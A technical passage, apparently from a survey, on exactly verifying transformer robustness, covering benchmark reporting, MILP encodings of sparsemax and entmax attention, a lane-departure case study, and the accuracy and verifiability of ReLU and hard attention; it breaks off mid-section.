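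For whole-image perturbations, the evidence for branch and bound on softmax transformers covers only networks with two or three layers and at most 16 patches, and changes of at most one brightness level. These networks misclassify about 40% of images even without perturbation. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the number of tokens, so verification quickly becomes harder for longer inputs. The smaller benchmark network has 96 attention scores and the larger one has 2,304, excluding those from any extra classification token.

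### What to report

A count such as "123 of 200" means little without the conditions behind it. The ViT benchmark fixes most of them:

| Setting | Value in the 2026 ViT benchmark |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 2 or 3 layers, 3 heads, 4 or 16 patches, batch normalization |
| Training | PGD, in one network with a small interval loss |
| Clean accuracy | 59.78% and 62.21% |
| Perturbation | up to 1/255 for every pixel value |
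| Excluded images | refuted by PGD, or easily proved by a CROWN-like method |
| Time limit | 100 seconds per image |
| Hardware | cloud machine with an A10G GPU, for all six tools with results |
| Counterexample check | ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, no input tolerance |

Practitioners should also report the verifier's version and configuration, the numerical precision, the smallest certified margin and which quantities the search was allowed to split. This last detail matters because a tool that splits only ReLUs can do nearly as well as GenBaB on one transformer but may have nothing to split in another. They should count timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers separately, since more time can help only with timeouts.

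The report should also say how many images each filter removed. Suppose a network classifies 610 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack succeeds on 200 of them, plain CROWN verifies 250, and branch and bound verifies 98 of the remaining 160. Branch and bound's success rate on those 160 hard images is 61%, but the network's certified accuracy is 34.8%. Its true robust accuracy is between 34.8% and 41%, because 62 images remain undecided.

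## Sparsemax and entmax attention with exact encodings

A developer who can still retrain the transformer can avoid having to bound softmax by replacing it with sparsemax. Sparsemax turns a row of scores into weights by subtracting a threshold from each score and setting negative results to zero, so a solver can represent it exactly with a finite number of cases. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) proposed it for classifier outputs and attention, and found that it performed about as well as softmax on natural language inference.

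### Computing sparsemax

The probability simplex is the set of all lists of K nonnegative weights that sum to one. Sparsemax returns the point of the simplex closest to the scores z_1 to z_K:

sparsemax(z) = the p in the simplex that minimizes (p_1 − z_1)² + … + (p_K − z_K)².

The threshold τ that sparsemax subtracts from every score comes from a sort:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and call them u_1 to u_K.
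2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k·u_k > u_1 + … + u_k.
3. Set τ = (u_1 + … + u_k − 1)/k.
4. Set p_i = max(z_i − τ, 0) for every token.

For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, step 2 looks like this:

| k | 1 + k·u_k | Sum of the top k scores | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.1 | no |

So k = 2, the threshold is (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

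The k tokens with positive weight form the support. While the support stays the same, the sparsemax weights are a linear function of the scores plus a constant. Raising a supported score by a small δ raises its own weight by δ(1 − 1/k) and lowers every other supported weight by δ/k. Small changes to scores outside the support have no effect. Any nonempty set of tokens can be the support, so sparsemax over a row of K tokens has 2^K − 1 linear pieces, or 1,023 for ten tokens.

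As with softmax, adding a constant to all scores does not change the weights sparsemax assigns, and a token with a higher score never gets a lower weight. But sparsemax gives exactly zero weight to any token whose score is at least 1 below the highest, because the top weight, u_1 − τ, cannot exceed 1.

Sparsemax is also steeper than softmax. If two tokens have scores that differ by t, with t between 0 and 1, their sparsemax weights differ by t and their softmax weights by at most t/2. For the earlier row with values 0, 1 and 2 and scores between 0 and 1, the output is between 0.636 and 1.364 with softmax and between 0 and 2 with sparsemax. Training may compensate by making the scores smaller, so this does not show that a trained sparsemax network is more fragile.

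### Entmax is piecewise linear only at α = 2

Sparsemax belongs to a family called α-entmax, which has the form

p_i = max((α − 1)·z_i − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1)), for α > 1,

where τ again makes the weights sum to one. At α = 2 the exponent is one and the formula is sparsemax. As α approaches one, the result approaches softmax. The most common choice in between is α = 1.5, where the exponent is two and each weight is a square. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5:

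| Function | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.528 | 0.354 | 0.118 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.639 | 0.359 | 0.002 |
| Sparsemax | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 |

It is tempting to call the whole family piecewise linear, since every member can produce exact zeros. That is wrong for α = 1.5. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, note that each sparsemax weight is a piecewise-linear function and that for other values of α the exponent adds curvature. With two tokens whose scores differ by t, between −2 and 2, 1.5-entmax gives the first token

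1/2 + t·√(8 − t²)/8,

and no finite set of straight segments reproduces that curve. The distinction matters in practice because most of the recent language models with entmax use α = 1.5.

### Encoding the sort

Liao and colleagues translate the sorting procedure into constraints line by line. They sort with a permutation matrix P, a K-by-K table of binary variables with exactly one 1 in every row and column:

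P_i1 + … + P_iK = 1 for every i, and P_1j + … + P_Kj = 1 for every j,

u_i = P_i1·z_1 + … + P_iK·z_K,

u_1 ≥ u_2 ≥ … ≥ u_K.

The products P_ij·z_j each contain a binary variable, so linear constraints can represent them exactly, like the selection step in hard attention.

For step 2, they define

ρ_k = 1 + k·u_k − (u_1 + … + u_k)

and a binary indicator ζ_k that should be 1 when ρ_k is positive and 0 otherwise. Two big-M constraints enforce this:

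ρ_k ≤ M⁺·ζ_k

−ρ_k + η ≤ M⁻_k·(1 − ζ_k), with η = 0.000001.

The solver works better with small constants, so Liao and colleagues derive the smallest valid ones. Because the scores are sorted, ρ_1 = 1 and the later ρ_k can only be lower, which makes M⁺ = 1 sufficient. If every score lies between l and u, then ρ_k is at least

λ_k = 1 − (k − 1)(u − l).

When λ_k is zero or negative, M⁻_k = |λ_k| + η. When λ_k is positive, position k is always in the support and the second constraint is unnecessary. In the numerical example, ρ is 1, 0.6 and −1.6, so ζ is 1, 1 and 0. If each score can move by 0.1, all scores lie between −0.6 and 1.1, and M⁻ is about 0.7 for the second position and 2.4 for the third.

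The number of supported tokens is s = ζ_1 + … + ζ_K. Writing T for the sum of their scores, the threshold has to satisfy

τ·s = T − 1.

This constraint is quadratic because both τ and s vary. The last step, p_i = max(z_i − τ, 0), has the form of a ReLU.

If ρ_k is positive but below η = 0.000001, neither value of ζ_k satisfies both constraints, so the program excludes that input and would miss a counterexample there. This gap is about as wide as a typical solver tolerance. Setting η to zero would safely remove it, because at ρ_k = 0 the kth score equals the threshold, and including it or leaving it out gives the same τ.

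Liao and colleagues also compute an interval for each weight before solving. A weight is lowest when its own score is at its lower bound and all the others are at their upper bounds, and highest in the opposite case. With a movement of 0.1 in each score, the example gives

| Token | Score range | Weight range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 to −0.4 | 0 |

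The first two weights are always positive and the third is always zero, so the support is fixed. Sparsemax is then linear over the whole box and, like a stable ReLU, needs no binary variables. In the experiments of Liao and colleagues, the intervals for the attention weights were usually about a tenth as wide as the trivial range from 0 to 1. When a weight is certain to be zero, its product with the value vector also drops out, which never happens with softmax because its weights are always positive.

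### A shorter encoding without the sort

The sort is only a way of computing the projection. A solver does not need the procedure, only conditions that hold for the right answer and for nothing else, and for a convex minimization problem the optimality conditions do this. *Aggregate to Adapt* (2025), a paper on graph neural networks, writes them out for sparsemax. They introduce one extra variable μ_i per token:

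p_i = z_i − τ + μ_i

p_i ≥ 0, μ_i ≥ 0, and p_i and μ_i are never both positive

p_1 + … + p_K = 1.

If p_i is positive, μ_i is zero and p_i = z_i − τ. If z_i is below τ, p_i is zero and μ_i = τ − z_i. The objective is strictly convex, so exactly one p satisfies the conditions. In the example, τ = 0.3 and μ = (0, 0, 0.8).

One binary variable a_i per token expresses "never both positive":

p_i ≤ a_i and μ_i ≤ M_i·(1 − a_i).

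No weight exceeds one, so one suffices as the constant in the first constraint. In the second, M_i can be the largest upper bound on any score minus the lower bound on z_i, because τ never exceeds the highest score. All these constraints are linear. They don't need to divide by the size of the support, because requiring the weights to sum to one already determines τ.

| Tokens in the row | Binary variables with the sort | Binary variables without it |
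|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 120 | 10 |
| 32 | 1,088 | 32 |

(The middle column counts K² for the permutation, K for the support and K for the final maximum.)

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) published this encoding before Liao and colleagues wrote theirs. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, they applied it to networks that take bids and return each bidder's chance of winning each item. They replaced the output softmax with sparsemax and added its optimality conditions to an integer program. Where the derivation above uses a binary variable, they used a "special ordered set", a constraint that allows at most one of the listed variables to be nonzero, which avoids the constant M_i. Their version also has a second multiplier for the condition p_i ≤ 1. This multiplier is redundant because nonnegative weights that sum to one cannot exceed one. The outputs of the integer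 program and the actual network differed by about 0.000001.

Curry and colleagues did not use the encoding inside attention, but it applies unchanged to a row of attention scores. Neither paper compares the two encodings, so the effect on solving time is unknown. Fewer binary variables do not always make a program faster to solve. But the permutation matrix has another disadvantage, because when two scores tie, two different matrices describe the same input and the solver may explore both.

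The same approach also gives an exact encoding of 1.5-entmax. Let r_i be the quantity before squaring, and require

r_i = z_i/2 − τ + μ_i, p_i = r_i², p_1 + … + p_K = 1,

with r_i and μ_i nonnegative and never both positive. This needs K squares per row, so it does not fit a MILP, but it does fit a program that already accepts products of variables. For other values of α the encoding can become longer. At α = 4/3, for example, the weights are cubes and each needs two multiplications.

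### The lane-departure experiment

Liao and colleagues tested their method on a network that warns drivers before they leave their lane. Its input covers one second of driving in ten steps, each a token with 14 features such as speed, acceleration and the time to a collision with nearby vehicles. The network predicts whether the car will leave its lane, on which side and when. The data come from drone recordings of German highways.

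The transformer has two heads of width 4 and a feed-forward layer with 8 hidden units per token. The ReLU networks trained for comparison replace attention with a small feed-forward network with 16 hidden units. The table gives the share of predictions in which the direction is correct.

| Network | Layer normalization | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax transformer | standard | 98.01% | 98.50% |
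| Softmax transformer | standard | 98.01% | 98.55% |
| ReLU network | standard | 97.62% | 97.81% |
| Sparsemax transformer | linear | 98.31% | 98.52% |
| Softmax transformer | linear | 97.95% | 98.61% |
| ReLU network | linear | 97.46% | 97.89% |
| Sparsemax transformer | none | 98.34% | 98.54% |
| Softmax transformer | none | 98.21% | 98.64% |
| ReLU network | none | 97.68% | 97.92% |

With one layer, sparsemax did at least as well as softmax, and with two layers it was behind by at most 0.1 percentage points. These are the best results from training, with no measure of variation between runs, so differences this small mean little, and sparsemax did not visibly hurt performance on this task. The transformers' advantage over the ReLU networks was clearer for the time of departure. The one-layer sparsemax network with linear normalization predicted it to within a tenth of a second in 88.46%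 of cases, compared with 83.55% for the ReLU network.

They ran verification on that one-layer sparsemax network and allowed changes only to the last token, keeping its yes-or-no features fixed. The program still had roughly 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints, 400 general constraints (such as maxima and absolute values) and 2,500 binary variables. Ten tokens and two heads give 20 rows of attention. If every row had a full permutation matrix and support indicators, these account for 2,200 of the binary variables, where the shorter encoding would need 200. Only one score can vary in 18 of the rows, so most of the values being sorted are constants, although a solver's preprocessing may remove some of this sorting.

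The program looks for the closest input that changes the predicted direction. Liao and colleagues sped up the search by dividing it into shells. For example, the solver first searches changes up to 0.01, then changes between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. Early shells have narrow ranges and tight bounds, and the first shell that contains a counterexample also contains the closest one. If time runs out, the solver has still proved that the completed shells contain no counterexample.

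| Technique | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,367 s | 3,603 s |
| Ordinary intervals | 1,704 s | 3,605 s |
| Intervals including sparsemax | 950 s | 2,937 s |
| Shells of width 0.005 | 278 s | 1,277 s |
| Sparsemax intervals, shells of width 0.005 | 297 s | 1,413 s |
| Sparsemax intervals, shells of width 0.01 | 223 s | 644 s |

The best combination was about ten times faster than the plain program. Most of the gain came from the shells, and at a width of 0.005 the sparsemax intervals didn't help further. The averages cover only five inputs, and the plain program reached its time limit on some of them, so its true mean time would be higher.

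Liao and colleagues asked whether the transformer was more robust than the ReLU network. They measured the distance to the nearest counterexample as the sum of absolute changes, up to 0.03. Of 60 inputs, the transformer was more robust on 26 and the ReLU network on 32, with two ties. The difference was clearer in a second test, for which they trained five networks of each kind and checked 20 inputs per network at a distance of 0.01. They proved robustness in all 100 checks of the ReLU networks but in only 69 of the 100 checks of the transformers. In the other 31, the nearest counterexample was at an average distance of 0.0041.

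This is evidence against assuming that a more accurate transformer is also more robust. The comparison includes no softmax transformer, so it is unclear whether attention or sparsemax is responsible. Sparsemax's steeper response could be part of the explanation, and attacking the softmax versions would have been an easy first check. All the networks are very small, with about 1,600 neurons.

### What "exact" means when products remain

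The program for the transformer is an MIQCP because attention still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. The ReLU networks in the same comparison needed only a MILP.

Fixing all the binary variables in a MILP leaves a linear program, but in an MIQCP it leaves products of continuous variables, so the solver must also run branch and bound on the ranges of these variables, much as GenBaB does on softmax transformers. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ranjan, Park et al., 2024) describes such algorithms as underdeveloped compared with MILP technology and formulates its verification problems using only linear pieces.

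"Exact" therefore describes the encoding. The constraints contain no approximation of the network, so the true solution of the program is the true closest counterexample. The solver finds it only to within its tolerances, and only if it finishes. Liao and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Counterexample found, search complete | The closest counterexample, to within tolerance |
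| Counterexample found, time out | The network is not robust, but a closer counterexample may exist |
| No counterexample, time out | Robustness within the completed shells |
| All shells ruled out | Robustness within the whole allowed distance |

Without the speed-ups, the solver finished its search on one of the three inputs described in detail. On the second, it found a counterexample but could not raise the lower bound on the distance above zero, and on the third it established nothing within the hour.

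The auction networks give a rough idea of how much solving time multiplication adds. One design multiplies two variables to obtain each payment, while the other outputs the payment directly and needs only linear constraints. With one bidder and two items, Curry and colleagues' mean solving time was 7.2 seconds with multiplication and 0.034 seconds without it. With two bidders, it was 5.8 seconds with multiplication and 5.5 without for the first bidder, and 7.5 with and 2.5 without for the second. The ratios range from almost 1 to about 200, but they are only a rough guide because the designs were trained differently.

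Newer theory also points to the products as the main obstacle. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the worst case of a single softmax head is NP-hard with only two tokens if the query varies and the tokens lie in boxes. If the query is fixed, however, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact worst case, even though the head has a softmax. Let h_j be the value of token j in the direction of interest. The output is at most r when

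exp(s_1)·(h_1 − r) + … + exp(s_K)·(h_K − r) ≤ 0.

With a fixed query, s_j and h_j depend only on token j, so the verifier can minimize each term separately. The lowest possible output is the r at which the sum of these minima is zero. In the earlier example of a token whose score and value both equal x, this gives the exact minimum of −0.269, whereas separate ranges for score and value gave −0.731.

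This weakens the case for replacing the softmax when only one head matters and its query does not change. For varying queries, Ataei relaxes the problem into a convex program whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, the resulting bound was tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These bounds cover one head at a time, but with sparsemax a general-purpose solver can handle all heads and layers in one program, as long as the network is small enough.

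### Accuracy in larger models

Results from a lane-departure network are weak evidence about language or image models of a useful size. Evidence from larger models is mostly favourable, but most of it is for 1.5-entmax.

The main recent results for sparsemax itself come from Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025), in *AdaSplash*. They took two existing text encoders, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, and continued their training on 2 billion tokens with softmax, 1.5-entmax or sparsemax. For the sparse versions, they raised α gradually from 1 to its final value over the first billion tokens. They then tested how well the models rank documents for a query, on a scale from 0 to 100:

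| Model | Attention | SciFact | NFCorpus | FiQA | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | softmax | 51.7 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 60.1 |
| RoBERTa | 1.5-entmax | 50.8 | 24.2 | 27.6 | 71.0 |
| RoBERTa | sparsemax | 52.2 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 65.5 |
| ModernBERT | softmax | 57.7 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 67.6 |
| ModernBERT | 1.5-entmax | 58.4 | 25.7 | 29.6 | 75.2 |
| ModernBERT | sparsemax | 58.0 | 25.4 | 29.3 | 71.1 |

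Sparsemax beat softmax in seven of the eight comparisons. It did worse than 1.5-entmax on all four ModernBERT tests, perhaps because it discards some relevant tokens. Changing α gradually is also useful for verification because it lets a developer convert a trained softmax model instead of training a new one from scratch, though the converted model still needs its own proof.

For models that generate text, *AdaSplash* reports results only for α = 1.5. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a validation loss of 3.263 with 1.5-entmax and 3.283 with softmax.

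Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. On short texts, 1.5-entmax and softmax performed about equally well. On scientific articles of 16,000 tokens, eight times the training length, 1.5-entmax had a perplexity of 10.07 and softmax 12.71 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better). They attribute the difference to softmax giving every token some weight, so that irrelevant tokens take a growing share as the text gets longer, whereas entmax can give them zero weight.

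Models with plain 1.5-entmax found one hidden fact in 16,000 tokens only 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% for softmax. A variant that learns how strongly to scale the attention scores succeeded 97.4% of the time. This variant is harder to verify because it computes its scaling factor from the input with a softplus, a tanh and a power, which brings exponentials back into the attention layer and adds another product.

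Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *AdaSplash-2*, training models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. They combined softmax and 1.5-entmax with two ways of encoding a token's position. RoPE rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. NAPE gives half the attention heads a penalty that grows with distance and the other half no position information.

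| Test | Position method | Softmax | 1.5-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts, 350 million parameters | RoPE | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| Short texts, 350 million parameters | NAPE | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| Short texts, 1 billion parameters | RoPE | 52.5 | 51.2 |
| Short texts, 1 billion parameters | NAPE | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| Long-text tasks at 32,000 tokens, 1 billion | RoPE | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| Long-text tasks at 32,000 tokens, 1 billion | NAPE | 36.8 | 39.4 |
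| Learning from examples at 32,000 tokens, 1 billion | RoPE | 38.2 | 39.3 |
| Learning from examples at 32,000 tokens, 1 billion | NAPE | 46.1 | 62.2 |

The larger entmax model did worse than softmax on short texts and on the long-text tasks when it used RoPE, but did equally well or better on all of them with NAPE. Replacing softmax with entmax in an existing design may therefore reduce accuracy unless the position method changes too. Neither position method complicates an exact encoding, because for a fixed position RoPE's rotation is linear and NAPE's penalty is a constant.

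Speed used to be another argument against sparse attention, since finding τ takes more work than summing exponentials. Gonçalves and colleagues reduce that work by sorting the scores into a few bins to get a close first guess at τ. When more than about 60% of the blocks of attention weights are zero, their training step is about as fast as or faster than FlashAttention-2, a standard fast implementation of softmax attention. They have not yet built an equally fast version for running a trained model.

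At these sizes, verification is a much bigger obstacle than accuracy. No property of the billion-parameter model has been proved exactly, and Liao and colleagues' solver took minutes on a one-layer transformer with a single perturbed token.

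## ReLU attention

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold that depends on every score in the row. ReLU attention always cuts off at zero, and it divides by the number of tokens K instead of making the weights sum to one:

w_j = ReLU(s_j) / K.

For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the weights are 0.333, 0.2 and 0. If the first score rises to 2, its weight doubles and the other two stay the same.

### Why the weights need a divisor

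At the start of training, about half the scores are negative. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, ReLU(s) averages 0.40, so without a divisor the weights in a row of 1,000 tokens add up to about 400, whereas softmax weights add up to one. Dividing by the number of tokens, K, keeps the total near 0.40 at any length.

*Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (Wortsman, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced this scaling but did not explain why it works. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it works because the output then approaches a finite limit as the sequence grows. That paper studies sigmoid attention, a close relative with weights sigmoid(s_j − ln K). Its early failures in training came from very large attention outputs in the first steps, and subtracting ln K prevents these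 in much the same way as dividing by K.

The divisor also lets ReLU attention compute averages. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) points out that without it, repeating the whole input doubles the output, although the average of the tokens is unchanged. Padding is still a problem, because adding two tokens with negative scores to an input of two tokens with positive scores halves the output. Tokens with very low scores would barely change the output of softmax attention.

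For a verifier the divisor costs nothing, because K is a constant once the query specifies the number of tokens.

### Accuracy in image models

Earlier attempts to replace the softmax with a ReLU reduced accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues found that dividing the ReLU's output by K recovers much of that accuracy. They trained small to large vision transformers on ImageNet-21k, a collection of photographs in about 21,000 categories, and report that ReLU attention can "approach or match" softmax attention for the same amount of computation. They show the remaining gap only in plots.

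*Interpret Vision Transformers as ConvNets with Dynamic Convolutions* (2023) reports the effect of replacing softmax with ReLU and a constant scale in DeiT-S, a small image classifier. Accuracy fell from 80.53% to 80.03% with absolute position information, and from 80.96% to 80.93% with relative position information.

Ramapuram and colleagues had less success with the 2023 recipe, which fell short of softmax until they added LayerScale, a learned factor that multiplies each layer's output. ReLU attention did as well as sigmoid attention on images when they used LayerScale and also normalized the queries and keys. LayerScale is constant after training, so a verifier can treat it as part of an affine layer, but normalizing the queries and keys adds a division that depends on the input. In speech recognition, ReLU attention was unstable and less accurate.

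### Language models

The most direct recent comparison comes from Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*. They trained a 162-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the same 10-billion-token dataset with each kind of attention:

| Attention | Validation loss | Weights that are exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
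| Softmax | 3.1196 | 0% |
| Entmax | 3.1941 | 43% |
| ReLU, normalized output | 3.1657 | 94% |
| ReLU with a rising threshold, squared | 3.1320 | 92% |
| Difference of two such maps | 3.1190 | 99% |

The method in the third row applies layer normalization to the output instead of using a divisor. This normalization cancels any common factor in the weights. Plain ReLU is slightly worse than softmax here but better than entmax, which matched or beat softmax in the *AdaSplash* experiments.

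The rising threshold addresses a weakness of the fixed cut-off at zero. The highest score that an irrelevant token gets by chance grows with the number of tokens, so noise builds up in long texts. The threshold is constant for a given position, so it doesn't make verification harder. The rest of the design does, because it rescales queries and keys to length one, squares the positive part of each score and normalizes the output. The squaring is hard to give up, since without it the best model's loss rose from 3.1190 to 3.2068, which is worse than plain ReLU.

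Huang, Ding and colleagues say that plain ReLU attention often does worse than softmax on long texts. But it did better than softmax on all four of their own long-text tests, scoring 10.77 against 8.82 on questions about scientific papers, for example. All the scores are low, so this isn't strong evidence either way.

Moffatt, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, start from trained softmax models and replace the softmax with a ReLU during fine-tuning. Their formula has neither a divisor nor a normalization of the output, which makes it the simplest of these language-model variants to encode. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the results for two sizes of the Qwen2 model were:

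| Model | Loss with softmax | Loss with ReLU | HellaSwag with softmax | HellaSwag with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.493 | 3.716 | 31.3% | 31.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.378 | 3.379 | 33.4% | 34.0% |

Using ReLU attention barely worsened the larger model's validation loss. The HellaSwag scores add little evidence, because guessing among the four answer options already gives 25%. In a separate experiment, training for 20,000 steps with softmax and then 10,000 with ReLU gave a lower loss than 30,000 steps with ReLU alone, and took 12 hours instead of 17. Converting a softmax model late in training is therefore probably better than training with ReLU attention from the start.

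The largest test of attention without the sum-to-one rule used sigmoid weights. Ramapuram and colleagues trained language models with 7 billion parameters and an extra normalization after attention. Their average score over a set of standard tests was 59.6% with sigmoid and 59.0% with softmax. At 1 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens, sigmoid attention without the extra normalization scored 48.2% and softmax 49.2%. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) found sigmoid more stable in a stress test on models of single-cell data. Training with softmax diverged between steps 40,000 and 60,000, while the sigmoid model completed all 80,000.

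These results show that large models can work without attention weights that sum to one, but a sigmoid still contains an exponential. *Softpick* (2025) tested a rectified softmax, which also contains an exponential, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025), another variant, trained successfully as a language model but had a higher loss than softmax. The largest of these tests with plain ReLU weights used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

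### What becomes easier to prove

With softmax or sparsemax, a verifier has to consider the whole row to bound one weight. With ReLU attention it needs only that token's score, say between l and u:

| Score range | Weight | Binary variables |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l ≥ 0 | s_j / K | 0 |
| l < 0 < u | ReLU(s_j) / K | 1 |

As with sparsemax, if a weight is always zero, the verifier can drop its product with the value vector. If every score in a row is negative, all the row's weights are zero, and so is its output. Softmax weights can't all be zero because they sum to one. This is one reason softmax models often put most of their weight on an irrelevant token, usually the first.

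A score box also loses less information with ReLU than with softmax. Each weight depends only on its own score, so any combination of weights within their separate ranges can occur. To minimize a weighted sum c_1·w_1 + … + c_K·w_K, the verifier sets each score to its lower bound if its coefficient is positive and to its upper bound if its coefficient is negative. This gives the exact minimum over the box, without the sorting that Vertex-Softmax needs.

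ReLU attention also helps branch and bound, because splitting a score at zero makes its weight linear in the score on each branch. Existing verifiers split ReLUs the same way. ReLU attention still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, so an exact encoding is still an MIQCP, not a MILP.

The big-M constraints for a ReLU use a binary variable, and the choice of constants in them matters here. *FLARE* reports that fine-tuning pushed the scores towards negative values, so a typical range might be −8 to 0.5. With a separate constant for each end of the range, the relaxed ReLU can reach 0.47 at a score of zero. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) also describes a version with one shared constant, which would be 8 for this range and would allow a value of 4.

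The number of binary variables a real model needs depends on how many scores can change sign. In *FLARE*, 98.9% of the attention weights were zero. With 1,024 tokens, where each token attends only to itself and earlier ones, a head has 524,800 scores, and at that rate about 5,800 of them would be positive. But a weight that is zero for one input may not stay zero throughout the perturbation box. A score of −0.01 may cross zero under a tiny perturbation, while a score of −5 probably won't, and sparsity figures count both as zero weights.

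### What is lost when weights do not sum to one

The output of softmax attention is a weighted average of the value vectors, so it always stays within their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. If the values are single numbers, the output lies between the lowest and the highest. ReLU attention does not guarantee that the output stays within the convex hull.

Take two tokens with fixed values 4 and 6. The ReLU output is

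(4·ReLU(s_1) + 6·ReLU(s_2)) / 2 = 2·ReLU(s_1) + 3·ReLU(s_2).

The exact output ranges for different score boxes are:

| Score 1 | Score 2 | Softmax output | ReLU output | Binary variables for ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to −0.5 | −2.5 to −1.5 | 4.24 to 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 4.54 to 5.46 | 0 to 2.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 4.04 to 4.24 | 3 to 5 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 4.24 to 5.00 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 0 |
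| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 4.00 to 6.00 | 0 to 50 | 0 |

The fourth row differs from the first only in that both scores are 3 higher. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so its output range is the same in both rows. The ReLU output goes from a constant zero, the easiest possible case for a verifier, to a range of width 5. In the last row, the bounds on the scores are very loose. The softmax output still stays between 4 and 6, but the ReLU output can reach 50.

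These widths somewhat exaggerate ReLU's disadvantage, because a trained ReLU model would have different scores and its next layer could scale the output down. In the fourth row, the ReLU range is ±36% of its midpoint and the softmax range is ±8%.

Uncertainty about the values can grow too. If the scores are fixed and every value can move by up to 0.1, a softmax output moves by at most 0.1, while a ReLU output moves by up to 0.1 times the total weight. That is 0.15 for scores of 2 and 1, and 1.0 for two scores of 10. The total weights multiply over several layers, although a total weight below one shrinks the uncertainty.

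The divisor limits the influence of any single token in a long row. Suppose 100 tokens each score 0, and a perturbation can raise one score to 6. That token's softmax weight rises from 0.01 to 0.80, while its ReLU weight rises from 0 to only 0.06. This favours ReLU attention when the attacker can change one word. However, a ReLU model that concentrates on one token must give it a score of 100 for its weight to reach one. If training compensates with large scores or values, the bounds grow too.

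Softmax attention can be extremely sensitive to its input, even though softmax outputs are bounded. Ramapuram and colleagues prove that if all token vectors have length at most R, the sensitivity of sigmoid attention grows no faster than R². They cite an earlier result that the sensitivity of softmax attention can reach at least cR²·exp(cR²) for some positive constant c. Their proof for sigmoid attention uses only the size and slope of each weight as a function of its score, so it also gives a bound proportional to R² for ReLU attention divided by K. They caution that such worst cases are a poor guide to sensitivity on typical inputs.

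A developer could control the scale of the output by normalizing it, as most of the language models above do. This reintroduces the division found in layer normalization, which loosens the bounds most when all scores in a row are close to zero. Without normalization, that is the easiest case for bounding ReLU attention.

### No published verification so far

No one appears to have published a verification of a transformer with ReLU attention, either exact or with bounds. The closest exact result is for sparsemax, by Liao and colleagues, and the extension they propose is better softmax bounds. Liu and colleagues use ReLUs only in proofs about softmax models.

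The size of the encoding can be calculated without an experiment. In the lane-departure network with only the last token perturbed, 38 attention scores can change: one in each of 18 rows and all ten in each of the other two. ReLU attention would therefore need at most 38 binary variables, compared with 200 for the short sparsemax encoding if it covers every row in full.

That count doesn't predict the solving time, because the solver also has to branch on the products, and wider output ranges make the products' relaxations looser. Nobody has measured how many scores keep their sign over a perturbation box, or whether the simpler weights make up for the wider ranges. The lane-departure network would be a good test case because it is small enough for exact solving, and retraining it with ReLU attention would allow a direct comparison with sparsemax on accuracy, robustness and time.

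## Training and exactly verifying hard-attention transformers

Hard attention gives the whole weight to the token with the highest score, so the weights in a row still sum to one, unlike in ReLU attention. Its versions differ in how they treat ties. Leftmost hard attention picks the first of the tied tokens, rightmost hard attention picks the last, and averaging hard attention divides the weight equally among them. For the scores 2, 2 and 0 and the values 10, 0 and −10, the leftmost version outputs 10, the rightmost 0 and the averaging version 5. *PENCIL* (2025) defines the averaging version as the limit of softmax as the temperature that divides the scores goes to zero.

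With scores 2, 1 and 0, the output is 10. It stays exactly 10 as the second score rises towards 2, then drops to 0 once that score passes 2. The derivative with respect to every score is therefore zero, except at a tie, where it does not exist. Gradient descent can still adjust the winning token's value vector, but the scores provide no useful gradient for changing the queries and keys.

### Training the selection

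The simplest remedy is to train with softmax and lower its temperature T gradually. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, this gives:

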